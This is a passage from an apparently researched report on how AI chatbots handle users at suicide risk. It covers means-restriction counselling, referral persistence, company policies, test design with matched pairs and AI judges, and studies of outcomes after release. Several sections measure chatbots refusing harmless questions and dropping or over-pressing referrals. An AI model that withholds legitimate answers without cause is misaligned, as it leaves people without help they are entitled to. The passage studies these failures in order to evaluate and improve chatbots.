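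The clearest change was among people who had been completely unwilling beforehand. Right after the conversation, 13 of 23 in the counselled group were at least somewhat open to the idea, compared with 5 of 24 in the other group. Six months later the figures were 11 of 18 and 9 of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also measured only what people said they were willing to do, and few people know in advance what they would agree to in a crisis.

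*A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* reports that in several randomised trials, counselling the person at risk or the parents of a young person made homes safer, and that the improvement lasted. *Reducing firearm access for youth at risk for suicide* found that brief counselling in a children's emergency department in the south-eastern United States was practical and acceptable to parents and other carers, who reported making changes afterwards.

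None of this shows that counselling prevents suicides. The Psychological Health Center of Excellence's *Lethal Means Safety Interventions for Suicide Prevention*, from the US military health system, describes a review in which counselling improved the storage of medicines and firearms, but the review had no information on suicide. The *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means* found no high-quality randomised trial with suicide attempts or deaths as the outcome. Studies of whether locked storage at home protects adults have mixed results. Studies of court orders that remove firearms from people in crisis are more encouraging, but unlike counselling, those orders are compulsory. The case for counselling therefore rests mostly on the population evidence on bans and barriers. Relying on that evidence seems reasonable, because the physical mechanism is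 the same and counselling takes only one conversation.

Many patients at risk never have that conversation. *“Lock to Live” for firearm and medication safety* lists reasons including lack of time, lack of training and clinicians' fear that asking about firearms will damage the relationship. Chatbots don't seem to be filling the gap. In the 29 papers that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, no chatbot suggested limiting access to means unless the user raised it. Later models may do better, since the papers only go up to December 2025. But the protocol in Goel's experiment doesn't mention means either, so a company that copied it word for word would get kinder replies that still didn't suggest limiting access.

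Some of this work has moved away from the clinic. *An Interactive Web-Based Lethal Means Safety Decision Aid for Suicidal Adults* reports a pilot trial of the aid at four emergency departments in Colorado, with patients who had firearms or medicines at home. *Successful pilot implementation of mailing lethal means safety devices to veterans* describes a crisis line for US veterans that mailed storage devices to callers. So the subject can be raised on a screen or by phone, though in both projects staff were in contact with the person.

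A chatbot can avoid suggesting a method by letting the person name the item. It can ask "Is there something you've thought of using?" without giving examples, and then refer to the item as "it". The chatbot needs to know whether the item is within reach and who could take it away, but not the rest of the plan. If the person mentions several items, the chatbot should treat them all alike, because saying that one matters more would compare methods. For the same reason, it should never suggest that swapping one item for another would be safer.

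A parent or partner of someone at risk needs to know what to lock up, so the chatbot can mention broad classes such as medicines and firearms, as prevention leaflets do. For firearms, it should also check local law, since US states have different rules on handing them to a friend or a shop.

Anestis and colleagues say these conversations are best held before a crisis. For a chatbot, that could mean a calm conversation a few days after a disclosure, when the person can think about who has a spare key. But many people will never come back, so the chatbot should also include a short version in the first conversation.

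### Crisis lines, safety plans and stories of coping

Nearly every policy relies on crisis lines, but the evidence for them is hard to interpret. People who call are already in serious danger. Among US veterans who contacted their crisis line, the suicide rate was 298 per 100,000 up to a year later, according to the same pilot report. We can't tell from that figure whether the calls helped, because nobody knows how many callers would have died without them, and researchers can hardly turn callers away at random. A crisis line certainly offers a person who can listen, assess and send help, and a chatbot can't fully replace any of that.

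A phone number is also less than a safety plan, which is a document that a patient and clinician write together, listing the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to limit access to means. Research on safety planning in adults is broadly favourable, but Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five studies of safety planning on its own and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. Psychiatric News' *Suicidality interventions show little efficacy among military personnel* reports a similar result for 24 trials in military populations, although crisis planning was only one of the treatments tested. The five studies had a moderate to high risk of bias and can't rule out a benefit for teenagers, but they are a poor basis for an app that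 presents a self-completed plan as protection.

Support for brief contact after an attempt is firmer. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials in adults, found that people who received such help had lower odds of another attempt (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95, 23 studies). If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have attempted again, that implies about 11 would do so with the help. Health services delivered these interventions to people they knew had made an attempt. A message from an app two days after a bad night is based on the same idea, but while some users may find it caring, others may feel watched.

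How the referral happens also seems to matter. *AI and Suicide Prevention* cites research on adolescents with depression or anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider introduces the patient directly to the next, worked much better than an electronic referral. Chatbots mostly make electronic referrals. They can get a little closer to a warm handoff by drafting a text for the user to send to a brother, or by explaining what happens when someone answers the user's call.

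The evidence for the Papageno effect, the idea that stories of coping help, comes from media stories about real people. A chatbot has no such story of its own and shouldn't invent one. It can point to accounts that charities publish, or ask the person how they coped on an earlier bad night.

### When the person says no

Many people will turn down the help a chatbot offers. Willingness to seek help tends to fall as symptoms get worse. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or an involuntary stay in hospital, and some come to a chatbot because they don't want to talk to anyone.

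Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined each referral up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. These referrals would satisfy the California law that has required companion chatbots since January to refer users who express suicidal thoughts.

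The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after a user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the subject after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

Persistence in referring users is easy to misread as quality. A chatbot that gives the number once and then asks whether the user is safe scores zero on this measure. After the change of subject, the Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, which almost never stopped referring users, asked in 0.7% of its replies. But the chatbots that stopped referring soonest also tended to present themselves as the user's support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention training teaches volunteers to do.

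Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was getting in the way. Asking can bring out answers like Owen's about the police. Those answers change what to suggest next, because a person who can't afford a therapist needs different help from one who fears being locked up.

The script can't show how a real person would have reacted, because the simulated user refused in the same words whatever the chatbot wrote. The researchers also tested the models outside the companies' apps. Newer versions gave up sooner than older ones in all five pairs tested, and the study can't show why. Companies may have trained models to stop pasting crisis numbers into every reply, which users dislike, and unintentionally reduced useful persistence as well.

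A workable rule would be for the chatbot to offer a referral, ask once what makes it hard to accept, and suggest something that addresses the reason. If the person still says no, the chatbot can keep talking without pressing the referral, and raise it again later if the danger rises or when the subject changes. Nobody has tested this rule against repeating the hotline number.

### How much support a chatbot should give

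Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, published in June 2026, sorts companies' responses into six common types, from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which turns a person's attention to what they can see, hear and touch. The organisation, a non-profit partnership of companies, universities and charities, drew partly on what company representatives told a workshop in March. Its earlier primer, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared what the companies had published by February:

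| Company | Published approach |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Validates feelings, points to professional care and offers grounding exercises |
| Anthropic | Trains Claude to agree less with hopeless thoughts, and shows a crisis banner when a classifier detects risk |
| Google | Shows crisis resources instead of continuing when a prompt looks high-risk |
| Meta | Gives developers a classifier that can block replies |
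| xAI | Bans promotion of self-harm and shows crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | No published policy |

Some of these have changed since then. Some chatbots coach a person through an exercise while others give a phone number and stop, and clinicians also disagree about which to do.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that refusals and stock referrals mainly protect companies from lawsuits. They want chatbots to act like the teachers and clergy whom prevention programmes train to notice a crisis, calm it and connect the person to help. Such a chatbot would help someone write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. They limit their argument to adults and older adolescents. Several of the group worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from their proposal to give legal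 protection to developers who follow agreed guidelines, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The protocol that Goel's clinicians helped to write takes nearly the opposite view of an acute crisis. The reply must connect the person to human help in under about 150 words, with no coping exercises or problem-solving. At the level below, where someone seems hopeless but not in immediate danger, the protocol allows one short exercise. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* asks for more, including safety planning in the moment and follow-up messages one to three days later, but also for limits that tighten as a young user becomes more vulnerable, including late at night.

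Much of this disagreement is about timing. All three want the chatbot to respond to the person and lead them towards other people, and a short reply suits someone who will act on it. The difficult case is a user in acute danger who has refused to contact the crisis line or their brother and has nobody else in mind. The chatbot then has nobody to lead them to that night, and a limit on late-night use would end the conversation at the worst moment. Continuing to talk while still withholding method information seems better than ending the conversation. This may do harm later if the same person returns every night for a month and has still told nobody.

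## Testing a policy before release

Developers can test whether a chatbot follows its suicide policy before anyone in danger relies on it. Published test suites help, but most test the model outside its app and in English, often with simulated users, so they show little about the app people will use. Few measure how often a chatbot turns away people with legitimate questions, such as a pharmacology student or a bereaved mother.

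### A plan in five steps

1. Choose the categories of question, and write down the reply the policy calls for in each.
2. Write matched pairs, in which the same question appears with and without signs of risk.
3. Add long conversations.
4. Have clinicians rate the replies.
5. Repeat the tests on the finished app.

The eleven kinds of question in the table of defaults are reasonable test categories. Writing down the expected replies before the test stops the team from adjusting the standard after seeing the results.

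A matched pair puts an identically worded question in two different contexts. For example, a question about medicine safety might follow messages about coursework in one version and a disclosure of suicidal thoughts in the other. If the testers repeat each version enough times to average out chance, any difference between the replies comes from the context. A third version, in which the user is sad but in no apparent danger, is useful because a model that reacts to any unhappy message would pass a test with only the first two.

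Multi-turn tests matter because a safe first reply doesn't guarantee safe later ones. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight models 500 three-turn scenarios in which a user intended to treat themselves with medication. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe, with rates for individual models ranging from 24.4% to 96.2%. A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed all of those failures, although the scenarios were not about suicide.

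A harder test starts in the middle of a conversation that is already going badly. Anthropic has a newer model continue real conversations that users have shared with the company, some of which older Claude models handled poorly. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers, but not how often conversations go wrong.

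In the fourth step, at least three clinicians should rate each reply independently, without knowing which model wrote it. They need training on sample conversations, and support because they will spend days reading about suicide. People can deliberately circumvent safeguards, so the developer should also have specialists try to do so in private.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a bad model could score well |
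|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Share of replies that contain method information or encourage suicide | By refusing everything |
| Missed risk | Share of conversations with signs of risk in which the chatbot neither asks about safety nor offers help | By treating every user as suicidal |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless questions on which the chatbot withholds an answer | By answering everything |
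| Quality of redirection | Clinicians' ratings of whether the chatbot asks directly, suggests help that fits and keeps the conversation open | By giving kind replies that also contain method information |
| Withholding gap | Share withheld in the risky version of a pair, minus the share withheld in the neutral version | By withholding too little in both versions |

The withholding gap needs the most explanation. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question that is harmless in most contexts, and 100 of them have shown signs of risk. Two models respond as follows:

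| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds after signs of risk | 95% | 95% |
| Withholds in a neutral context | 90% | 10% |
| Withholding gap | 5 points | 85 points |
| People showing risk who don't get the detail | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Other people who don't get it | 8,910 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |

A tester who looked only at the risky conversations would give both models the same score. But model A barely uses the context. For each person it protects, it withholds the detail from about 94 people without signs of risk, compared with about 10 for model B. A crude keyword filter could do as well as model A.

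Model A's one advantage is that it withholds the detail from 90% of the many people in danger who show no sign of it, compared with 10% for model B. But if the detail is dangerous enough for that to matter, the policy should withhold it from everyone, as it does with comparisons between methods. The gap should be close to zero for those comparisons, and also for statistics and first aid, which the chatbot should answer in both contexts. A large gap is a good sign only where the right answer depends on context, as with medicine safety or everyday items, so testers should calculate the gap separately for each category. They should also report both withholding rates, because a model that withholds 50% and 0% of the time has the same gap as one that withholds 95% and 45%.

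Ash, the mental health chatbot that Stamatis and colleagues audited, behaves somewhat like model A. On 30 questions that clinicians rated for risk, it directly answered about 5% of those rated very low and almost none of those rated high or very high. GPT-5 answered all of the very-low-risk questions and none of the very-high-risk ones. These figures compare different questions, so they only roughly substitute for matched pairs. Stamatis and colleagues point out that Ash's low answer rate could reflect careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance. Someone using a therapy app may not mind being asked why they want a statistic, but a student using a general chatbot probably would.

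### Noticing risk and asking about it

Recent models nearly always detect that something is wrong, but they often fail to ask about it. Some of the evidence comes from VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an open-source test suite from Spring Health, a US mental health company. One model plays 100 invented users, 90 of them at some level of suicide risk, and talks to the chatbot under test for up to 30 turns as each user. A second model then judges each conversation using up to 35 questions, nearly all yes-or-no. It rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. A full run cost about $220 per chatbot in May 2026.

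In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version, in which GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro talked with ten invented users. Clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed to recognise signs of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but they found a serious failure to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 53.3%. In 3.7% of ratings, the chatbot had shared information about a possible method.

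*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison using a different rubric, found the same weakness. It tested 33 models from 14 providers, with various instructions and settings, in 200 simulated conversations. These covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and 40 involved no risk. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk (finding out how serious and immediate the danger is). Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. GPT-5.2 had the highest score on suicide, 96.4.

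A test that checks only whether a reply mentions distress would pass many conversations in which the chatbot never asked the most important question.

### Why overall scores mislead

For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) collected 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets, including forum posts and counselling transcripts, and sent each one to five models three times. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the messages into crisis categories and scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table shows the share of replies it scored as harmful. Self-harm here means injury without intent to die.

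| Model | All messages | Suicidal ideation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look reassuring mainly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Grok 4 Fast's rate for self-harm was six times its overall rate. All five models are now old. Each test was a single message with no earlier conversation, so the study probably understates problems that build up over many turns. GPT-4o-mini judged its own replies, but it gave itself the lowest average of the five, so its scoring doesn't seem to have been biased in its own favour.

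The choice of suite matters just as much. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published suites on Ash and six general-purpose models. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, GPT-5.2 gave potentially harmful replies 29.0% of the time, GPT-5.1 44.0%, GPT-5 12.0% and Ash 0.4%. On two other suites, all the models scored close to 100%, so those suites no longer separate good models from mediocre ones. Depending on the suite, a company could truthfully report a near-perfect score for GPT-5.2 or a 29% rate of potentially harmful replies.

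That study also compared the suites with an audit of 20,000 real conversations, which is rare. The suites tested the models alone, while the audit covered Ash with its classifier and banner working. People in the real conversations often described risk indirectly, and one invented a private code unlike any question in the suites. But the people in the audit had agreed to share their data and had chosen a mental health app, so they may differ from users of a general chatbot.

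Reading real conversations is slow, but the audit shows how to limit the work. In September 2025, clinicians read all 276 conversations that the classifier had missed and an AI judge had flagged in at least one of four runs. Of these, 231 involved no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. By December the team had raised the threshold to three of four runs, which cut the number of conversations to read to 68. The team could justify the change because all three failures in September had been flagged in at least three runs.

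### What the developers report

AI companies publish test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, gives scores for two kinds of conversation about self-harm, with 1 as the best possible score:

| Model | User expresses intent | User asks for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 2025 | 0.893 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 | 0.893 | 0.943 |
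| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.959 | 0.979 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.950 |

Newer models did not always score better. On requests for instructions, GPT-5.1 Thinking fell 0.050 short of a perfect score, more than twice the shortfall of the model it replaced. OpenAI builds these tests from challenging examples in real traffic, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

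Scores for the same model can differ between OpenAI documents. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, it reported that the score for self-harm intent had risen from 0.874 to 0.933. The GPT-5.1 card, published weeks later, lists what appear to be the same two versions at 0.893 each. OpenAI had warned that the tests were new and might change. An auditor should therefore compare scores only if they come from the same table.

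OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to unsafe requests and needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones. It says the improvement extends to serious cases in which the risk emerges from the wider context. Matched pairs would test that claim, so an auditor would want each model's withholding rates for both the risky and the harmless prompts.

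Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very little over-refusal but some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the Claude.ai system prompt largely fixed these regressions, but only for people who use Anthropic's own app. Anthropic again found that its system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in general. It also noted that the model's replies in harm-reduction contexts were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable, and extra detail is a particular concern when the subject is a suicide method.

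Independent tests of Google's Gemini disagree. In the study by Stamatis and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave potentially harmful replies to 8.2% of the prompts on suicide and self-harm. It directly answered none of the five high-risk questions in the clinician-rated set, whereas Gemini's app answered 85% of them in the Cantor study. The two teams probably tested different versions, one through the API and the other in the app, and they used different AI judges. Each result applies only to the version, instructions and judge used in that test.

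### The bare model and the finished app

Testing a model alone takes few resources, but it leaves out much of what protects users. VERA-MH does not cover banners or escalation to human staff, and it treats every conversation as the user's first, so it can't test memory. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists seven mental health test suites from 2025, all of which reached the models through the API. It notes that companion apps, by contrast, add their own system prompts and often aim to keep people engaged.

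Adding sensible instructions doesn't reliably help either. Vowels and colleagues compared a basic prompt with a therapeutic prompt in 61 pairs of otherwise identical setups. The therapeutic prompt raised the score for handling risk in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. Some weak models improved a lot, while most strong ones changed little. Having the models reason for longer helped in 9 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 21.

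The app test should therefore use the same prompts, memory settings and classifiers that users will get. Testers also need to check things that no transcript from the bare model would show:

- whether the help banner appears, and whether it lists a service that works in the user's country
- whether a disclosure in one chat affects a question in the next
- whether the reply stays the same when the user's account is in teen mode
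- whether an alert reaches a trusted contact, using accounts that belong to the testers

### When clinicians disagree

There is no perfect standard to compare a chatbot with. In Bentley's study, agreement between clinicians was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they still disagreed on about a quarter of the ratings. Their most common disagreement was also the most serious, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The rubric makes this more likely because a single item can move a conversation from the top rating to the bottom one. All the raters worked for Spring Health and had trained together, so a more varied group would probably agree less.

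Clinicians find it particularly hard to agree on severity. In the K-Bench study, pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent. They agreed 83.3% of the time on whether the chatbot had explored the risk properly. A test plan should therefore score what the chatbot did, such as asking about suicide or leaving out a detail, and avoid depending on an exact level of risk.

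Majority voting can also hide a warning. If one of three clinicians calls a reply dangerous and the other two disagree, the reply counts as acceptable. Sending every such reply to a panel makes more sense, since the panel may find that the one clinician noticed something the others missed.

### AI judges

Clinicians can't read every test conversation, so most suites use a model as the judge. In the VERA-MH study, agreement between the judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. This doesn't make the judge better than a clinician, because a majority view is steadier than any one person's opinion and therefore easier to match. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, agreement among all the raters was 0.76, about the same as among the clinicians alone.

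The four AI judges caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the ratings that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, so a test suite that relied on the weakest judge would miss nearly one in four. GPT-4o, the main judge, also tended to be stricter than clinicians about guiding users to care and more lenient about whether the chatbot had asked about suicide. Not asking about suicide was the most common serious failure in the study, so clinicians should check a sample of the conversations that the judge passes as well as the ones it flags.

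High percentages of agreement can also mean little. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of 100 dialogues, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.33 to 0.39. The correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 80% and κ is 0.35, chance agreement must be about 69%. Two raters who both called most dialogues harmful without reading them would agree that often. The same caution applies to K-Bench, where clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on clinical judgement, because nearly every model got nearly full marks for it and there was little to disagree about.

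### Simulated users, languages and cultures

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations without asking people in distress to take part, but they don't behave quite like real people. Belli and colleagues found that early versions of their simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Clinicians in Bentley's study gave the realism of the simulated users' communication a median rating of 3 out of 5, and their most frequent complaint was repetition.

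A more serious problem is that simulated users may disclose suicidal thoughts they were instructed to hide. The team assigned each simulated user a level of openness about suicidal thoughts, but only 36.5% of clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level. Users who disclose little are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise as at risk. A test suite meant to include 30 guarded users may contain far fewer, which would make the chatbot appear to miss less risk than it does.

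Vowels and colleagues measured how similar their simulated users' messages were to those in 50 real conversations with a voice chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the service had excluded anyone who seemed to be at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated users resemble suicidal people. Real transcripts from people who consent, or reviews of the scripts by people who have lived through a suicidal crisis, would be a better check.

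VERA-MH and K-Bench are only in English, and VERA-MH's users mostly reflect life in the United States. Belli and colleagues warn against machine translation because indirect references to suicide differ between languages. A developer that releases a chatbot in Spanish or Hindi should have clinicians who work in that language write new cases, including local ways of hinting at despair. They should also check who a suggested crisis line will serve, and whether "tell your family" is safe advice for the person in the scenario.

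VERA-MH's test material is public, so anyone can inspect and rerun it, but a developer could also train a model to do well on its 100 users. Vowels and colleagues keep their scripts and scoring examples private, which protects the test but means outsiders must trust the people who run it. A developer can use a public suite for comparison and its own private cases to decide on release.

### How many conversations are enough

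If a chatbot gets through 300 test conversations of a certain kind without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in such conversations is below about 1%. A chatbot that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of getting through all 300 without a failure. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million such conversations. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate.

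| Conversations with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Up to 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |

An estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If each had one such conversation a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 13,500 failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

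The limit is often weaker than it looks, partly because testers repeat questions. If they put 30 questions to a chatbot ten times each, they have 300 replies but only 30 different questions. If the chatbot always handled a given question the same way, the repeats would add nothing and the limit would be 10%, not 1%. If its replies to the same question were only moderately alike (a correlation of 0.5), the 300 replies would count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit would be about 5.5%.

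The other reason is that the judge can miss harmful replies. If an AI judge catches 80% of them, a clean run of 300 replies is equivalent to only 240 perfectly judged replies, which raises the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 1.25%.

The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal. VERA-MH includes only ten users with no suicide risk, so its recommended two conversations per user give 20 chances to see a false alarm. A chatbot that raised none could still raise them in up to 14% of such conversations. Nearly all users of a general-purpose chatbot are in no danger, so that rate would affect a very large number of people. A test suite for such a chatbot needs far more harmless conversations, especially ones that sound alarming.

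Comparing two versions takes even more trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, testers need about 2,300 conversations with each version. If three clinicians each read all 4,600, at five minutes a conversation, the review would take about 1,150 hours in total. Most developers won't do this every time they change a system prompt, so they'll need an AI judge to read every conversation and clinicians to read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest. In categories where one reply can do permanent harm, such as requests for instructions, a single confirmed failure should delay the release until the developer has found the cause.

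## Measuring effects after release

A chatbot can pass every test before release and still prevent no deaths, because the tests score its replies, and a reply helps only if the person reads it, believes it and acts differently as a result. Bentley and colleagues compared their AI judge with clinicians' ratings of the same simulated conversations, so even a validated test shows only that clinicians approve of the replies. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who use high-scoring chatbots harm themselves less often.

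Media guidelines on reporting suicide give reason for caution, because they changed what journalists wrote in many countries but their effect on deaths is less certain. Suicides fell in Austria, but researchers found no clear change when they pooled the Austrian and Canadian studies. A chatbot's test score could even rise while its users do worse. If a company trains its model to urge a crisis line in every worrying conversation, clinicians may rate the replies more highly, but some people may stop confiding in the chatbot and tell nobody else. Tests with simulated users can't detect this, because simulated users don't stop using the chatbot.

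### Outcomes that could show an effect

| Outcome | Where the data are | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of help, such as calling a crisis line or telling a friend | App logs and follow-up questions | A tap on a phone number is not a conversation |
| Later disclosure of suicidal thoughts | Chat logs | A fall could mean recovery or concealment |
| Hospital visits for self-harm | Health records | Many people who harm themselves never go to hospital |
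| Deaths by suicide | Death registers | Deaths are rare, and registration can take months |

Use of help is the easiest outcome to study. Nepal and colleagues cite a randomised trial of suicide-prevention search ads that measured engagement, which is a precedent for randomising online offers of help. If 10% of people normally contact a service or a friend within two weeks of a disclosure, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect a rise to 12%. A trial on a widely used chatbot could recruit that many people within days, if they agreed to answer a follow-up question. More use of help would be encouraging, but it would not show that fewer people were harmed.

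All these outcomes need a comparison group. People tend to disclose suicidal thoughts when they feel worst, so many will feel better a month later whatever the chatbot wrote. Reporting only how users improved would credit the app with that recovery.

### How many people a study of deaths would need

The US suicide rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Belli and colleagues cite more than 48,000 deaths in 2024, in a population of about 340 million. To compare two groups with rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, researchers can estimate the number of person-years (one person followed for one year) from

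person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall of 10%, from 14 to 12.6 deaths per 100,000, a study would need about 10.65 million person-years in each group. Researchers would then expect 1,491 deaths in one group and 1,342 in the other. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such groups by about 53 deaths, so a gap of 149 would usually stand out.

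The required number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller:

| Fall in the suicide rate | Person-years in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 million |
| 10% | 10.65 million |
| 5% | 44 million |
| 1% | 1.1 billion |
| 0.5% | 4.5 billion |

Two groups of 10.65 million people, followed for a year, would together make up about 2.4% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Few suicide prevention programmes could enrol that many people, but one large chatbot product easily could.

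A 10% fall in the suicide rate among all users is a lot to expect. If one in 20 of the users who die by suicide had asked a chatbot something the policy covers, and the policy prevented one in ten of those deaths, the overall suicide rate would fall by 0.5%. Detecting that would require following every current ChatGPT user for about ten years.

A better plan is to study only people who have shown signs of suicide risk. Among US veterans who contacted their crisis line, the suicide rate over the following year was about 300 per 100,000. Detecting a 10% fall from that rate would take about 500,000 people in each group. If the rate among flagged chatbot users were only 100 per 100,000, it would take about 1.5 million per group. Either number is feasible for ChatGPT, which may have more than a million such users each week. The classifier would have to flag people before the two groups began to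 receive different replies. Otherwise, a policy that led people to hide their suicidal thoughts would remove them from the count and look safer than it was.

Belli and colleagues cite 2.2 million suicide attempts in the United States in 2024, about 46 for every death, so a study that measured attempts instead of deaths would need only about 230,000 person-years in each group. That is a minimum, because some people make several attempts, and repeat attempts add less information than attempts by different people.

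The company lacks data on outcomes. It may have only an email address and a record of logins, so when someone stops logging in, it can't tell whether they have died, recovered or moved to a competitor. Government registers record causes of death, but linking them to accounts would require a legal name, a date of birth and the user's consent, ideally given in a calm moment well before any crisis. An independent body, such as a university or a national statistics office, could match the records and return only totals for each group. It should match everyone who consented, not just flagged users, because a list of flagged users would reveal who had been in distress.

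People who hide suicidal thoughts may also be the most likely to refuse consent. If the company randomly assigns the replies among those who consent, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to those who refuse.

### What the means-restriction methods would need from a company

An interrupted time series uses the trend before a change to estimate what would have happened without it. In its simplest form,

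rate in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *A* + *d* × (months since the change)

where *A* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The existing trend is *b*, *c* is any sudden jump and *d* is any change in the slope. If a rate was already falling, *b* absorbs the fall and the policy gets no credit for it. Lim and colleagues recommend the method for future studies of means restriction, but only four of the studies they reviewed had used it. They also describe a pitfall. Before one medicine was withdrawn, doctors were encouraged to prescribe alternatives, so the trend began to change before the official date.

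*Attempted suicide rates before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* used monthly data on suicide attempts from electronic health records between January 2013 and February 2021, which suits this method. *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*, a Japanese study, gives eight time points before a change and eight after it as a general minimum. The team had only three yearly suicide rates from before the change, so they compared averages instead. A chatbot company that updates its model every month or two would rarely have eight stable months, though weekly counts could provide enough points. The company would have to keep a dated log of every change to the model, the system prompt and the classifier. It would also have to rerun one fixed detector over all the conversations, since a new detector can make distress appear to rise suddenly.

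A comparison group helps distinguish an intervention's effects from changes that affect everyone. A community trial in Taiwan restricted access to one item in one city and used two other cities for comparison. The table shows annual deaths per 100,000 people before and after the restriction.

| City | By the restricted method | By other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the restriction | 6.2 → 3.9 | 12.3 → 11.9 | 18.6 → 15.8 |
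| Comparison city 1 | 3.5 → 2.5 | 10.8 → 10.6 | 14.3 → 13.1 |
| Comparison city 2 | 5.3 → 4.7 | 14.9 → 14.8 | 20.2 → 19.5 |

Deaths by the restricted method fell by 2.3 per 100,000 in the city with the restriction, and by 1.0 and 0.6 in the two comparison cities without it, so the restriction might explain a fall of 1.3 to 1.7. The contrast with the first comparison city is weak in percentage terms, because deaths fell by 37% with the restriction and by 29% in that city. Deaths by other methods barely changed in any of the cities, so there is no sign that people switched methods.

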